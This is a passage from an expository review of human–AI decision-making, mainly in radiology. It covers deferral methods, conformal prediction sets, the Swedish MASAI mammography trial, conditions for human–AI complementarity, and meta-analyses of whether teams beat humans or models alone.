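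But the complementary model would give poor advice on standard films. Amin, Yin and Khanna (2026) warn in *Align When They Want, Complement When They Need!* that people lose trust in a model that contradicts them where they feel confident, and may then ignore it where they need it. The training helps only while the division of films stays in place. If the radiologist falls ill and the hospital lets the model report every film, accuracy drops to 74 per cent.

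### New radiologists and fewer labels

The methods above assume that the person who supplied the training answers will also receive the deferred cases. But hospital staff change, and few departments can ask each new radiologist to label thousands of films before taking deferred cases.

*Learning To Defer To A Population With Limited Demonstrations* (Ramgolam, Carneiro and Chen, 2025) describes a single model trained to recognise patterns in people's past decisions. Given a few of a new person's answers and the correct ones, the model predicts whether that person will label the next image correctly. In the hardest test on photographs of ten kinds of object, it had to learn each person's habits from 20 labelled images. As the number of labels grew, the results quickly approached those of a system trained on everyone's actual answers. All ten people were simulated, and each labelled eight kinds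 of object perfectly and the other two wrong every time, so their weaknesses were much easier to learn from 20 images than a real radiologist's would be.

*No Need for Learning to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025) describes a way to choose which cases go to a person without training a deferral rule. The software turns an existing model's output into a short list of plausible labels. The system accepts the label if there is only one, and otherwise sends the case to the expert who has been best at telling the listed labels apart. An X-ray that could show pneumonia or fluid might therefore go to a radiologist who is only average overall but rarely confuses the two.

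The hospital can add a colleague using only a small set of her past answers. On images of skin lesions, the trained methods used 8,000 labels from each expert, while this method used 840. Bary and colleagues report savings of up to 91.3 per cent without a loss of accuracy when labels are scarce, though trained methods can be the better choice when labels are plentiful. Their skin-lesion experts were also simulated.

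### Asking for information instead of a decision

Deferral gives each decision to either the model or the person, so the information the other has goes unused. *To Ask or Not to Ask* (Pugnana, De Toni and colleagues, 2025) describes an extreme case with four possible diagnoses. The model sees the patient's vital signs, which narrow the four to two. The doctor takes the patient's history, which also narrows them to two, but a different two. Each is right half the time, so no way of dividing the patients between them can exceed 50 per cent accuracy. If the doctor instead gives the model the history, the model can identify the diagnosis every time.

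The *learning to ask* method trains one model to work alone and another to use a person's contribution, which could be a diagnosis, a test result or a whole report. The hospital sets a budget, such as asking about 10 per cent of patients, and the system asks about the patients for whom the extra information should most reduce the expected error. In tests with synthetic and real expert data, the method did better than deferral when people supplied richer information than a label.

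*L2CU* (Pitawela, Carneiro and Chen, 2026) uses only the person's label, but adapts to new users. Each new user labels a small test set, and the software matches her mistakes to one of several known patterns, such as mistaking horses for deer. A model trained for that pattern then combines her label with the image and gives the final answer. The system excludes her if she does better on the test set than the underlying image model, so it is designed for people who are weaker than the model.

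Both methods change the person's role. A radiologist who receives a deferred film makes the final decision on it. If she instead answers a model's question, the model decides and may replace her correct label with a wrong one. Pitawela and colleagues measure how often this happens. The radiologist can correct the error only if the hospital shows her the final answer and lets her change it.

### Narrowing the person's options

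A system can also leave every decision to the person but shorten her list of possible answers. The list is called a *prediction set*. Paat and Shen (2025), in *Conformal Set-based Human-AI Complementarity with Multiple Experts*, describe the usual way to build one, *conformal prediction*. For the hospital it would work as follows:

1. Take 99 films with known answers that the model has not trained on.
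2. For each film, subtract the model's probability for the correct label from 1. A high score means that the model was badly wrong.
3. Sort the scores. For 90 per cent coverage, take the 90th smallest, which might be 0.80.
4. For a new film, list every label whose own score is 0.80 or less, meaning a probability of at least 0.20.

If the model gives a new film probabilities of 0.55 for pneumonia, 0.30 for fluid, 0.10 for a collapsed lung and 0.05 for a clear lung, the list contains pneumonia and fluid, and the radiologist chooses between them. The method guarantees that the list contains the correct label at least 90 per cent of the time on average, provided that new films resemble the 99 films. The rate can be lower for a particular disease or scanner.

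A *lenient* system lets the radiologist choose a label outside the list, while a *strict* one does not. Bary and colleagues cite earlier work by Straitouri and others in which strict systems produced more accurate decisions, because people who could choose a label outside the list often did so wrongly. But a strict system with 90 per cent coverage may omit the right answer for up to one film in ten, so the radiologist could see a collapsed lung and have no way to report it.

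The problem can get worse with several radiologists. Paat and Shen's method selects which experts' answers to combine for each case and drops anyone whose first answer was not on the model's list, so it would exclude the one radiologist who had noticed what the model left out. The method did improve accuracy in simulations based on real people's labels.

*Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (Straitouri, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) tested a system that limits which actions a person can take. In the study, 1,600 people played 16,000 rounds of a game about containing a forest fire. At each step, the player chose one burning square to put out. An AI agent scored the squares, and the player could choose only among those with scores close to the best. The researchers varied how close a score had to be, from a setting that left almost no choice to one that allowed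 every square.

At the best setting, players did 29.65 per cent better than people without help and 2.31 per cent better than the AI agent alone, on a measure based on how much forest caught fire. People playing alone did much worse than the agent, but they improved on it when they could choose only among its better options. The 2.31 per cent gain calls for some caution because the researchers picked the best of about 45 settings using the same data they used to measure the gain, although several settings beat the agent. They also acknowledge that one toy game may not represent real decisions.

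### Breast screening in Sweden

Most deferral research relies on simulated people, but a Swedish trial used an AI score to decide how many radiologists read real mammograms. Between 2021 and 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported reading or to the standard reading by two radiologists.

In the AI-supported group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 for the risk of cancer. One radiologist read each mammogram that scored 1 to 9, and two read each one that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score, and the software marked suspicious areas on mammograms that scored 8 or more. Every mammogram had at least one human reader, whereas some would have none under the proposal for New York's public hospitals.

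In *The Lancet Digital Health* in 2025, Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues reported the cancers found at screening. In *The Lancet* in January 2026, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues added the *interval cancers*, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening result and before the next screening.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
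| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False-positive rate | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Interval cancers | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |

With AI, radiologists did 44 per cent fewer readings and found 76 more cancers, at almost the same rate of false alarms. Finding more cancers isn't enough to show a benefit, since some of the extra ones might never have caused harm. Interval cancers are a better check on whether screening misses dangerous disease. Their rate was 12 per cent lower with AI, but the 95 per cent confidence interval ran from 35 per cent lower to 18 per cent higher. The trial was designed to show that the rate was no more than 20 per cent higher, and it did, but it doesn't establish that the rate was lower.

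The trial also can't show how much of the result came from the routing, because the radiologists saw the scores and marks too. The routing was simpler than learning to defer, since the software estimated the risk of cancer and not which radiologist would be right. The trial provides good evidence that a hospital can safely vary the number of readers, but much weaker evidence that it can safely remove the last one.

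### Where deferral goes wrong

**Confident mistakes** do not reach a person when the system relies on the model's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. Suppose the model gives itself a 0.95 chance of being right on films from the scanner whose tag misleads it, but is right on only 60 per cent of them. A radiologist is right on 90 per cent, which the system lowers to 0.85 by subtracting a penalty of 0.05 for asking. Because 0.95 is higher than 0.85, the system leaves the films to the model. If it had used the model's true accuracy, it would have sent them all to the radiologist. In the MASAI trial, one radiologist still read the films that the software scored as low risk, and so could catch a cancer it had missed. If the model decided such films alone, no radiologist would see them unless the hospital also sent a random sample for checking.

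People's accuracy also changes. The radiologist's estimated accuracy of 0.85 on film E comes from past films. If she is tired and her real accuracy has fallen to 0.72, the system should keep the film but will still send it to her. Her estimates are hardest to update for the kinds of film that the model keeps, because she no longer reads them. She may also be losing practice at reading them.

When a model takes the easy films, radiologists' workload falls by less than the number of films they read. If 700 of 1,000 films take 20 seconds each to read and the other 300 take three minutes, the easy ones make up 70 per cent of the films but only 21 per cent of the reading time. Cutting radiologists' hours by 70 per cent would leave them far too little time for the difficult films. MASAI's figure of 44 per cent also refers to readings, not hours.

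Researchers have proposed caps on how many cases a system may defer, such as the budget in learning to ask. A cap protects the radiologist's time but puts patients at greater risk. Raising the penalty for asking has the same effect. If a busy hospital raises it from 0.05 to 0.20, the radiologist's score on film E falls to 0.65 and the model keeps the film. Human review would shrink when the department was under most strain, even though nobody had decided that the model had become more reliable.

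Dividing cases between a model and a person can also make a system less fair than either is alone, so auditing them separately can miss the problem. Mozannar and Sontag tested deferral on 24,783 tweets with a simulated reviewer who was equally accurate on tweets in African-American English and other tweets. The share of harmless tweets flagged differed between the two groups by 0.23 for the model alone, 0.03 for the reviewer alone, and 0.45 when the system sent each tweet to whichever of them was more confident.

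All these problems are harder to find because the system controls which of its own decisions people see. The program that assigns cases, which Punzi and colleagues call an *orchestrator*, is usually a trained model that can make mistakes too. A radiologist can override the diagnosis on a film she receives, but not the decision to keep a film from her. If she suspects a faulty scanner, she can check the films the model kept only if the hospital gives her access.

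## What must hold for a person and a model to beat both alone?

Deferral gives each film to either the model or the radiologist. If both examine the same film before she settles the report, each may catch mistakes that the other makes. *Complementarity*, also called synergy, means that the radiologist with the model does better than the radiologist alone and better than the model alone. Ferrario, Facchini and Durán (2026), in *Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions*, state the condition in terms of losses, where *L* is the average error on a set of cases with known answers:

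$$L_{\text{team}} < \min\{L_{\text{person}},\; L_{\text{model}}\}$$

Suppose that, working alone, the radiologist misreads 10 per cent of films and the model misreads 8 per cent. To beat both, they must together misread fewer than 8 per cent. If they misread 9 per cent, the result is only *augmentation*, which means the person does better with the model than without it.

Augmentation is easy to achieve when the model is more accurate than the person. *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* points out that the person can achieve it by accepting every output. Her judgement then adds nothing to the accuracy of the reports, so the hospital needs another reason to involve her, such as a legal one.

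In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) name two further outcomes. *Impairment* means the person does worse with the model than without it. *Automation* is the most accurate choice when the model alone beats the person both with and without the model's help, as it does at the error rates above.

The team's answer can differ from both the person's and the model's first answers. For example, a radiologist and a model estimating a tumour's size could settle on the average of their two estimates. *Tree-Based Formalization of Multi-Agent Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) extends the definition to larger groups, where the result also depends on who takes part and the order in which they exchange answers.

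### Eight patterns of right and wrong

Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, work out what complementarity requires from three facts about each case: whether the person's own judgement was right, whether the model was right, and whether the final decision was right. With 1 for right and 0 for wrong, there are eight patterns:

| Pattern | Person | Model | Final decision | What happened |
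|---|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | A shared error stood |
| 001 | Wrong | Wrong | Right | The person escaped a shared error |
| 010 | Wrong | Right | Wrong | The person wrongly prevailed |
| 011 | Wrong | Right | Right | The model rightly prevailed |
| 100 | Right | Wrong | Wrong | The model wrongly prevailed |
| 101 | Right | Wrong | Right | The person rightly prevailed |
| 110 | Right | Right | Wrong | The person abandoned a shared right answer |
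| 111 | Right | Right | Right | A shared right answer stood |

The first digit matters because older measures compared only the model's advice with the final decision. According to *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), those measures count both 001 and 101 as "appropriate reliance", although the person started out wrong in 001 and right in 101.

Each party's accuracy is the sum of four patterns. If *p* is the share of cases with a given pattern, then

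$$\begin{aligned}
\text{team} &= p_{001}+p_{011}+p_{101}+p_{111}\\
\text{model} &= p_{010}+p_{011}+p_{110}+p_{111}\\
\text{person} &= p_{100}+p_{101}+p_{110}+p_{111}
\end{aligned}$$

The team and the model share the terms for 011 and 111, which cancel when we compare the two. The terms for 101 and 111 cancel in the same way when we compare the team with the person. This leaves two conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}
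\text{team beats model:}\quad & p_{001}+p_{101} > p_{010}+p_{110}\\
\text{team beats person:}\quad & p_{001}+p_{011} > p_{100}+p_{110}
\end{aligned}$$

The cases that everyone gets right are usually the most common, but they have no effect on either condition.

People rarely reject an answer that they and the model share. If they never do, patterns 001 and 110 disappear and each condition compares just two patterns. Campagner and colleagues call the first condition *human correction*, which means that when the person and model disagree and the person's answer becomes final, it is right more often than wrong. The second is *algorithmic correction*, which means the same for disagreements where the model's answer becomes final. If people never reject shared answers, a team achieves complementarity exactly when both conditions hold.

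When the model is more accurate than the person, human correction is enough by itself. The model's lead means that

$$p_{010}+p_{011} > p_{100}+p_{101}$$

If *p*₁₀₁ is larger than *p*₀₁₀, then *p*₀₁₁ has to be larger than *p*₁₀₀, a condition called algorithmic correction. A hospital with a superior model therefore needs to know whether its radiologists are right in more than half of the cases where they overrule it. Dr A, who corrected 80 outputs and spoiled 20, passes this test, and Dr B, who corrected 10 and spoiled 90, fails it.

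A person can accept most of a model's good advice and reject most of its bad advice, and the team can still do worse than the model alone. Suppose a radiologist and a model disagree on 120 films, and the model is right on 100 of them and the radiologist on the other 20. If she accepts the model's answer on 60 of the 100 and keeps her own on 15 of the 20, the team gets 75 films right, while the model alone would have got 100.

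### Knees and colons

Campagner and colleagues applied these conditions to seven clinical datasets. In each, doctors gave a diagnosis unaided, saw the output of a real or simulated model, and then gave a final diagnosis.

In one study, 12 radiologists classified knee lesions on MRI scans with help from a simulated model. They correctly overrode the model 202 times and wrongly overrode it 238 times. They also corrected one error they had shared with the model and abandoned 11 right answers they had shared with it. Compared with the model alone, the team therefore gained 203 right answers and lost 249, a net loss of 46, and scored 77 per cent to the model's 80. Compared with the radiologists alone, the team gained 47 right answers and lost 32, a net gain of 15 out of 1,548, or about one percentage point. The result was augmentation, because the team beat the radiologists alone, but not complementarity,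 which would have required it to beat the model as well.

The radiologist or the model had the right answer in 95 per cent of the readings, so most of the team's errors came from choosing the wrong one of their two answers.

In the colorectal endoscopy study, 21 endoscopists used a real model to judge from 504 videos whether growths in the bowel were adenomas, a type that can turn into cancer. The endoscopists scored 80 per cent with the model and 77 per cent alone, while the model alone scored 73 per cent. When they disagreed with the model and kept their own answer, they were right 954 times and wrong 251 times. Including cases where they first agreed with the model and then changed their answer, they were right where the model was wrong 1,199 times and wrong where it was right 424 times. They changed 1,072 of their own initial answers from wrong to right and 713 from right to wrong.

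That study, *Experimental evidence of effective human–AI collaboration in medical decision-making* (Reverberi, Rigon and colleagues, 2022), also examined how the endoscopists chose between the model's diagnosis and their own. The model's output could change or vanish from one video frame to the next, and the endoscopists took this as a sign of low confidence. The model was right 91 per cent of the time when they thought its confidence was very high, and 67 per cent when they thought it was very low. When they had first disagreed with the model, they switched to its diagnosis in 89 per cent of cases where its confidence seemed very high and 28 per cent where it seemed very low. They were also more likely to keep their own diagnosis when they had felt sure of it.

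Whether the team beat the model depends on how the model is scored. Its score of 73 per cent counts an output as an error if the endoscopist found it uncertain or didn't notice it. About 1,500 of the model's 2,865 "errors" were such cases, so in many of the 954 cases where the endoscopist "prevailed" there may have been no opposing answer. When software interpreted the output instead, the model scored 79.3 per cent with uncertain outputs counted as errors, just below the team's 80.2. It scored about 85 per cent on the cases where it gave a definite answer, but those may have been easier.

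Practice could also explain part of the endoscopists' improvement. They first watched all the videos without the model's diagnoses, then watched them again with the diagnoses at least two weeks later. Nobody told them the right answers in between, which makes a large practice effect less likely.

### Three successes in seven

| Study | Model | Person alone | Model alone | Team | Person prevailed: rightly / wrongly |
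|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | Simulated | 76% | 80% | 77% | 202 / 238 |
| Heart tracings (ECG) | Simulated | 59% | 70% | 66% | 71 / 102 |
| Spinal X-rays | Real | 79% | 78% | 88% | 45 / 9 |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | Simulated | 73% | 83% | 78% | 410 / 649 |
| Endoscopy, inflammation | Simulated | 78% | 81% | 80% | 336 / 350 |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | Simulated | 83% | 80% | 84% | 494 / 345 |
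| Endoscopy, colorectal lesions | Real | 77% | 73% | 80% | 954 / 251 |

Doctors working with the model beat doctors alone in all seven studies, but they beat both the doctors alone and the model alone in only three. Human correction held only in those three studies, while algorithmic correction held in all seven.

Five of the seven studies used simulated models, including all four in which complementarity failed. Doctors may learn to recognise a real system's weaknesses in a way that simulated advice doesn't allow, so these studies are a poor guide to how often complementarity would occur in hospitals. In three of the seven, the published totals also don't match the number of readers multiplied by the number of cases. For example, seven orthopaedists reading 12 spinal X-rays would produce 84 readings, but the counts add up to 288.

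A yes or no also leaves out how close some results were. In the inflammation study, the team would have matched the model with 21 more right answers out of 4,480. In the ulcerative colitis study, the team beat the doctors by 70 answers out of 4,336, even though the doctors rejected the model's correct advice about twice as often as they accepted it.

The spinal X-ray study had the largest gain, nine percentage points, even though the doctors did badly on cases where they had agreed with the model. In those cases they abandoned 16 right answers and corrected only 10 wrong ones, a net loss of six. The margin of human correction was 36 (45 minus 9) and the margin of algorithmic correction was 33 (38 minus 5), both well above six. Campagner and colleagues prove that, in general, complementarity occurs exactly when each margin is larger than the net loss on shared answers.

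### No safe formula for combining two opinions

The doctors in these studies decided case by case whether to follow the model. A hospital could instead have software make the decision by combining a probability from the radiologist with one from the model. Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) proved in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* that no fixed rule for combining the two probabilities is safe unless it almost always follows the same party.

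They assume that both parties are *calibrated*, meaning that their stated probabilities match how often the predictions come true. For example, of the films to which a calibrated radiologist gives a 0.75 probability of disease, 75 per cent show disease. They call a rule *reliable* if it never does worse than the less accurate party, whatever the set of cases. This requirement is modest because a reliable rule may still do worse than the more accurate party. Even so, every reliable rule always follows the same party, except when another party is completely certain.

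The proof constructs a set of cases on which any other rule fails. The following 18 films, built by the same method, defeat a rule that averages the two probabilities and reports disease if the result is above 0.5:

| Films | Truth | Radiologist | Model | Average | Rule's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Clear | 0.33 | 0.75 | 0.54 | Wrong |
| 1 | Disease | 0.33 | 1 | 0.67 | Right |
| 6 | Disease | 1 | 0.75 | 0.88 | Right |
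| 2 | Clear | 0.75 | 0.33 | 0.54 | Wrong |
| 1 | Disease | 1 | 0.33 | 0.67 | Right |
| 6 | Disease | 0.75 | 1 | 0.88 | Right |

The radiologist and the model are both calibrated. For example, the radiologist gives three films a 0.33 probability of disease, and one of the three shows disease. Each alone gets 15 of the 18 films right. Averaging their probabilities gets 14 right, because it reports disease on all four clear films. Following the more confident of the two makes the same four mistakes.

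From calibration, the hospital knows how often a film shows disease when the radiologist says 0.33, but not how often it does when she says 0.33 and the model says 0.75. The hospital can learn the second rate from records of both parties' past answers. In the table, every film with that combination shows a clear lung, and a rule that used this pattern would get all 18 films right. Systems that learn to defer rely on records of both parties' answers.

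The theorem also doesn't apply when the decision uses extra information about the case, because it covers only rules that use the two probabilities alone. A radiologist who sees that the model disagrees can look at the film again or read the patient's history. For this reason, Campagner and colleagues let the final decision depend on the circumstances of each case.

The theorem also allows one party to correct the other's obvious errors. The hospital could follow the model except when the radiologist is certain that it is wrong, for instance because it flagged pneumonia on an X-ray of a hand. Being 95 per cent sure isn't enough, because that figure may be accurate across all her cases but not across those where the model disagrees. People may also feel certain when they shouldn't. In the colorectal study, when endoscopists reported very high confidence, their unaided diagnoses were right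 only 85 per cent of the time.

Peng and colleagues show that a rule which sometimes beats both parties must do worse than both on some other set of cases, but a particular hospital may never encounter such a set. Campagner and colleagues therefore go too far when they take the theorem to mean that complementarity is generally impossible for fixed rules that depend only on the parties' accuracy. The theorem also concerns yes-or-no decisions scored by accuracy. If the hospital instead scored the probabilities by squared error, averaging them would never do worse than the worse party.

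### The dominance trap

In all four studies without complementarity, the model was more accurate than the doctors. Campagner and colleagues call this the *dominance trap*. They suggest that people rely too much on a strong model and stop correcting it, so the team can't do better than the model.

Their own counts suggest a different explanation. The doctors in those four studies kept their answer 85 to 91 per cent of the time when they were right and the model was wrong, but also 59 to 84 per cent of the time when they were wrong and the model was right. They were still correcting the model, but they also rejected much of its good advice.

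A strong model can make complementarity harder even if people's behaviour stays the same. Let *R* be the number of cases in which only the person is right, and *W* the number in which only the model is right. If she keeps a share *k* of her right answers and a share *s* of her wrong ones, human correction requires

$$kR > sW$$

As the model improves, it makes fewer errors for her to correct, so *R* falls. It also gets more of the cases she gets wrong right, so *W* rises. In the bleeding-risk study, *R* was 485 and *W* was 1,025. The doctors kept 85 per cent of their right answers, so to beat the model they could keep at most 40 per cent of their wrong ones, but they kept 63 per cent. In the colorectal study, where the model had the lower score, *R* was 1,494 and *W* was 1,078, which left much more room for mistaken overrides.

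The choice of remedy depends on which explanation is right. To protect human correction, Campagner and colleagues recommend slowing people down, for example by requiring them to give their own judgement before they see the model's. But the doctors in all seven studies already did this, and human correction still failed in four of the studies. Campagner and colleagues also recommend showing how reliable the model is on each case. This fits the counts better because it could help people accept good advice as well as reject bad advice. The endoscopists' use of the flickering output also supports it.

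Amin and colleagues reach a related conclusion from a mathematical model of how people combine evidence. They divide the effect of a model's advice into the value of the information it adds and the harm people do by misusing it. One common misuse is *correlation neglect*, or treating two opinions as independent when they rest on the same evidence.

Suppose that 1 per cent of patients have a disease, and the hospital treats anyone whose probability of having it is above 50 per cent. The radiologist's evidence multiplies the odds by 15, which raises the probability to 13 per cent. The model's evidence does the same. If the two rely on different signs, the odds rise by a factor of 225 and the probability is 69 per cent, so the hospital treats a patient it would not have treated on either's evidence alone. But if both rely on the same shadow, the probability is still 13 per cent. A radiologist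 who counts the shadow twice will put the probability at 69 per cent and treat a patient who is probably healthy.

What happens as models improve therefore depends on how much of the model's information the person already has:

| Overlap | Best arrangement as the model improves |
|---|---|
| Low | Person with model, then model alone |
| Intermediate | Person alone, then person with model, then model alone |
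| High | Person alone, then model alone |

In all three rows, the model eventually does best alone. This follows from the assumption that people keep double-counting shared evidence however good the model becomes. If people learned to use its advice better, the team would keep its advantage for longer. The analysis is purely theoretical, so a hospital can't use it to work out how close its own model is to doing best alone.

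### What a past success is evidence of

Complementarity describes how a team did on cases with known answers. Ferrario and colleagues argue that it therefore shouldn't be the only standard for judging people who work with models. A radiologist looking at a new film can't check whether she and the model will do better on it than either would alone, because the correct answer isn't known yet.

Complementarity is also a relative standard. If a person is right 40 per cent of the time, a model 45 per cent and the two together 50 per cent, the team meets the standard but is wrong half the time. A team may also do better on average while doing worse for one group of patients.

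Nor does the usual definition take account of what the improvement costs. Ferrario and colleagues propose a net gain,

$$\Delta_{\text{net}} = \Delta - \lambda c$$

where Δ is the reduction in error compared with the better party alone, *c* is the cost of working together, and λ is the smallest reduction that the institution will accept per unit of cost. Suppose the team makes 10 fewer errors per 1,000 films than the model alone but needs 20 extra hours of radiologists' time. A hospital that expects each extra hour to prevent at least one error would want 20 fewer errors, so it would judge this improvement too expensive. Another hospital might accept it, which is why Ferrario and colleagues want institutions to publish and justify their value of λ.

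They also object that complementarity lacks a theory. To address this, they draw on *reliabilism*, the philosophical view that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. A patient can't check the film herself, but she can have good reason to believe the report if the radiologist and the model form a reliable process. Past complementarity is some evidence that they do. Other evidence comes from how well the task and the testing meet medical standards, and from the hospital's arrangements for training, monitoring and reporting errors.

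On this account, complementarity is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliability. A radiologist who accepts every answer from a model that is always right can't improve on the model, but the process is still reliable. A team that beats two poor performers may still be unreliable. Ferrario and colleagues describe a forensic examiner who uses software to compare recorded voices. She and the software nearly always agree, so working together adds little accuracy. A court can still trust the laboratory because its staff use the software only under tested conditions, review each other's work and have their skills tested.

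This account explains why complementarity matters to someone who wasn't involved in the decision, but it doesn't settle how much each kind of evidence should count. Ferrario and colleagues accept that the weights depend on the setting, so two regulators could judge the same hospital differently. They advise regulators against requiring complementarity by law, because organisations would then aim for a narrow win over the better party and might neglect everything else that makes a process reliable. They recommend instead that hospitals keep monitoring their teams and retest them when something changes. For example, a model update could make earlier results a poor guide, because the radiologists would have learned to spot the old version's errors.

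## How often do human–AI teams beat both alone in experiments?

Doctors with a model beat both the doctors alone and the model alone in three of the seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues examined. Seven studies are too few to show how common this is. In two *meta-analyses*, which combine the results of many experiments statistically, people usually did better with a model than without one, but on average the team did worse than the person or the model alone, whichever was better.

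### How a meta-analysis combines experiments

One experiment may measure accuracy on scans, another the quality of a summary on a seven-point scale, and a third the minutes a task takes. To compare them, researchers divide the difference between two average scores by the standard deviation, which measures how much individual scores vary. *Hedges' g* is this ratio with a small correction for experiments that have few participants:

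$$g = \left(1 - \frac{3}{4N-9}\right)\frac{M_{\text{team}} - M_{\text{base}}}{s}$$

Here *M* is an average score, *s* is the standard deviation and *N* is the total number of participants. Suppose 20 radiologists average 80 per cent alone, 20 others average 85 per cent with a model, and *s* is 10 points. The ratio is 0.5, and the correction lowers it to 0.49. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect, 0.5 a medium one and 0.8 a large one. If the radiologists' scores varied half as much, the same five-point gain would give a *g* of about 1, so *g* alone can't tell us how many more patients would be diagnosed correctly.

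Each such result is an *effect size*, and a meta-analysis averages them. In a simple version, the weight of result *i* is

$$w_i = \frac{1}{v_i + \tau^2}$$

where *v*ᵢ is the variance that comes from testing a limited number of people, and τ² is the variance of the true effects across experiments. If true effects differ widely, τ² dominates and large experiments count for little more than small ones. With the τ² of 1.19 from the first meta-analysis below, an experiment with 1,000 people would count only about 8 per cent more than one with 40. Both meta-analyses use a more elaborate version, because one experiment can supply several effect sizes that aren't independent.

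### Two pools of experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Every experiment had measured people alone, the AI alone and the two together. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), an update from October 2026, covers only generative AI and shares hardly any studies with the earlier paper. It also included experiments that had not tested the AI alone, which made up the great majority.

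| | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of AI | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Effect sizes | 370, from 106 experiments | 1,955, from 420 papers |
| Team against person alone | 0.64 (0.53 to 0.74) | 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61) |
| Team against the better of the two | −0.23 (−0.39 to −0.07) | −0.35 (−0.52 to −0.18), from 171 effect sizes |

The brackets give 95 per cent confidence intervals. On a test where scores have a standard deviation of 10 points, the 2026 figures would mean that people working with the AI score 5.3 points higher than people working alone, but 3.5 points lower than the better of the person and the AI working alone. The experiments therefore show augmentation on average, but not complementarity.

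Individual results vary widely around these averages. In the 2024 pool, sampling error accounted for only about 2 per cent of the variation in the complementarity results. The true effects had a standard deviation of about 1.1, nearly five times the average shortfall. Among 315 effect sizes that measured decision accuracy, the human–AI team outscored both the human alone and the AI alone in 140, or 44 per cent. A hospital could not predict from the average of −0.23 alone whether its own radiologists would gain or lose.

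The 2024 results also seemed to improve with time, from an average of −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to 0.11 for those from the first half of 2023. The update shows no sign that teams using generative AI have continued this trend, but its studies cover different tasks and can't be compared directly with the earlier ones.

### Who was stronger alone

The clearest pattern in the 2024 pool was that teams, on average, beat both people and AI alone when the people were better than the AI (average effect size 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). The AI was better in 249 of the 370 comparisons.

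In more than 95 per cent of the systems, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's output. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They point to one research team that used the same design and an equally accurate AI for different tasks:

| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
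| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

These results fit the explanation but don't prove it, because people also had more chances to correct the AI on the birds than on the reviews. If their errors were independent of the AI's, people would be right and the AI wrong on about 22 per cent of the birds, and the AI right and people wrong on about 14 per cent. For the reviews, the figures would be 15 and 33 per cent. People would have to be far more selective about overriding the AI on reviews just to match its accuracy, as the counts of who corrects whom in the previous section imply.

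The team's average effect size also differed significantly between decisions, where people chose among options or gave a number (−0.27), and creative tasks such as writing (0.19). Only 34 effect sizes came from creative tasks, and the confidence interval ran from −0.09 to 0.48, so the gain on those tasks was not statistically significant.

Relative ability was also the strongest predictor of augmentation in the 2026 update, with people gaining more from the AI when it was better than they were. The AI alone clearly outperformed people alone on decisions, but the two performed more alike on creative tasks.

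### Dividing the work

In most of these experiments, the person and the AI each attempted the whole task. Only three experiments in the 2024 pool fixed in advance which part each would do:

| Task | Division of labour | Person | AI | Team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing patients' rehabilitation | Therapists comment on the features the AI uses, and the AI makes the assessment | 75% | 87% | 93% |
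| Classifying images | The AI keeps an image if it is more confident than it predicts the person would be | 67% | 75% | 84% |
| Summarising posts | The AI writes a draft and a person edits it | 5.8 out of 7 | 4.7 | 5.5 |

The first two teams beat both parties, but people wrote better summaries without the AI's draft. In the rehabilitation study, each side supplied something the other lacked. An editor who starts from a weak draft may spend her effort repairing it instead of writing something better herself. The three experiments averaged 0.22, with an interval from −0.42 to 0.87, so we can't tell from them whether dividing the work helps.

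In the 2026 update, experiments with some division of labour showed more augmentation (*p* = 0.005) and better results relative to the stronger party (*p* = 0.031). The *p*-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if there were no real difference. People also gained more when the AI explained its output (*p* = 0.002), and crowdworkers gained less than other participants (*p* < 0.001). In 2024, none of these three characteristics made a significant difference.

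Vaccaro and colleagues call these findings exploratory. They tested each characteristic separately, so they can't tell whether dividing the work helped or whether researchers who divided it had also chosen more suitable tasks. They also didn't correct for the number of characteristics they tested. Someone who tests 20 characteristics that have no effect will, on average, find one with a *p*-value below 0.05. The result for division of labour and complementarity would not be significant after a standard correction for even two tests. To find out whether dividing the work helps, researchers would have to compare divided and undivided work on the same task.

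### How far to trust the update

The complementarity figure comes from 54 experiments, compared with 451 for the augmentation figure. Researchers who test the AI alone may choose different tasks from researchers who don't, perhaps ones that an AI can complete without help. Without the eight experiments that differed most from the rest, the average complementarity figure shrinks from −0.35 to −0.20 but remains clearly negative.

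Comparing the team with the better of two measured scores also makes the team look slightly worse than it is. If a radiologist and a model are both truly 80 per cent accurate, one will score higher than the other by chance on a limited test, and that higher score will usually exceed 80 per cent. A team that is also 80 per cent accurate will then appear to do worse than the better of the two. This effect is largest when the two are closely matched, so it is unlikely to explain the large shortfall where the AI was much stronger.

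The augmentation figure may be too high, since smaller experiments reported larger effects. This can happen when journals publish small studies only if their results are striking. The complementarity results showed no statistically significant sign of this pattern.

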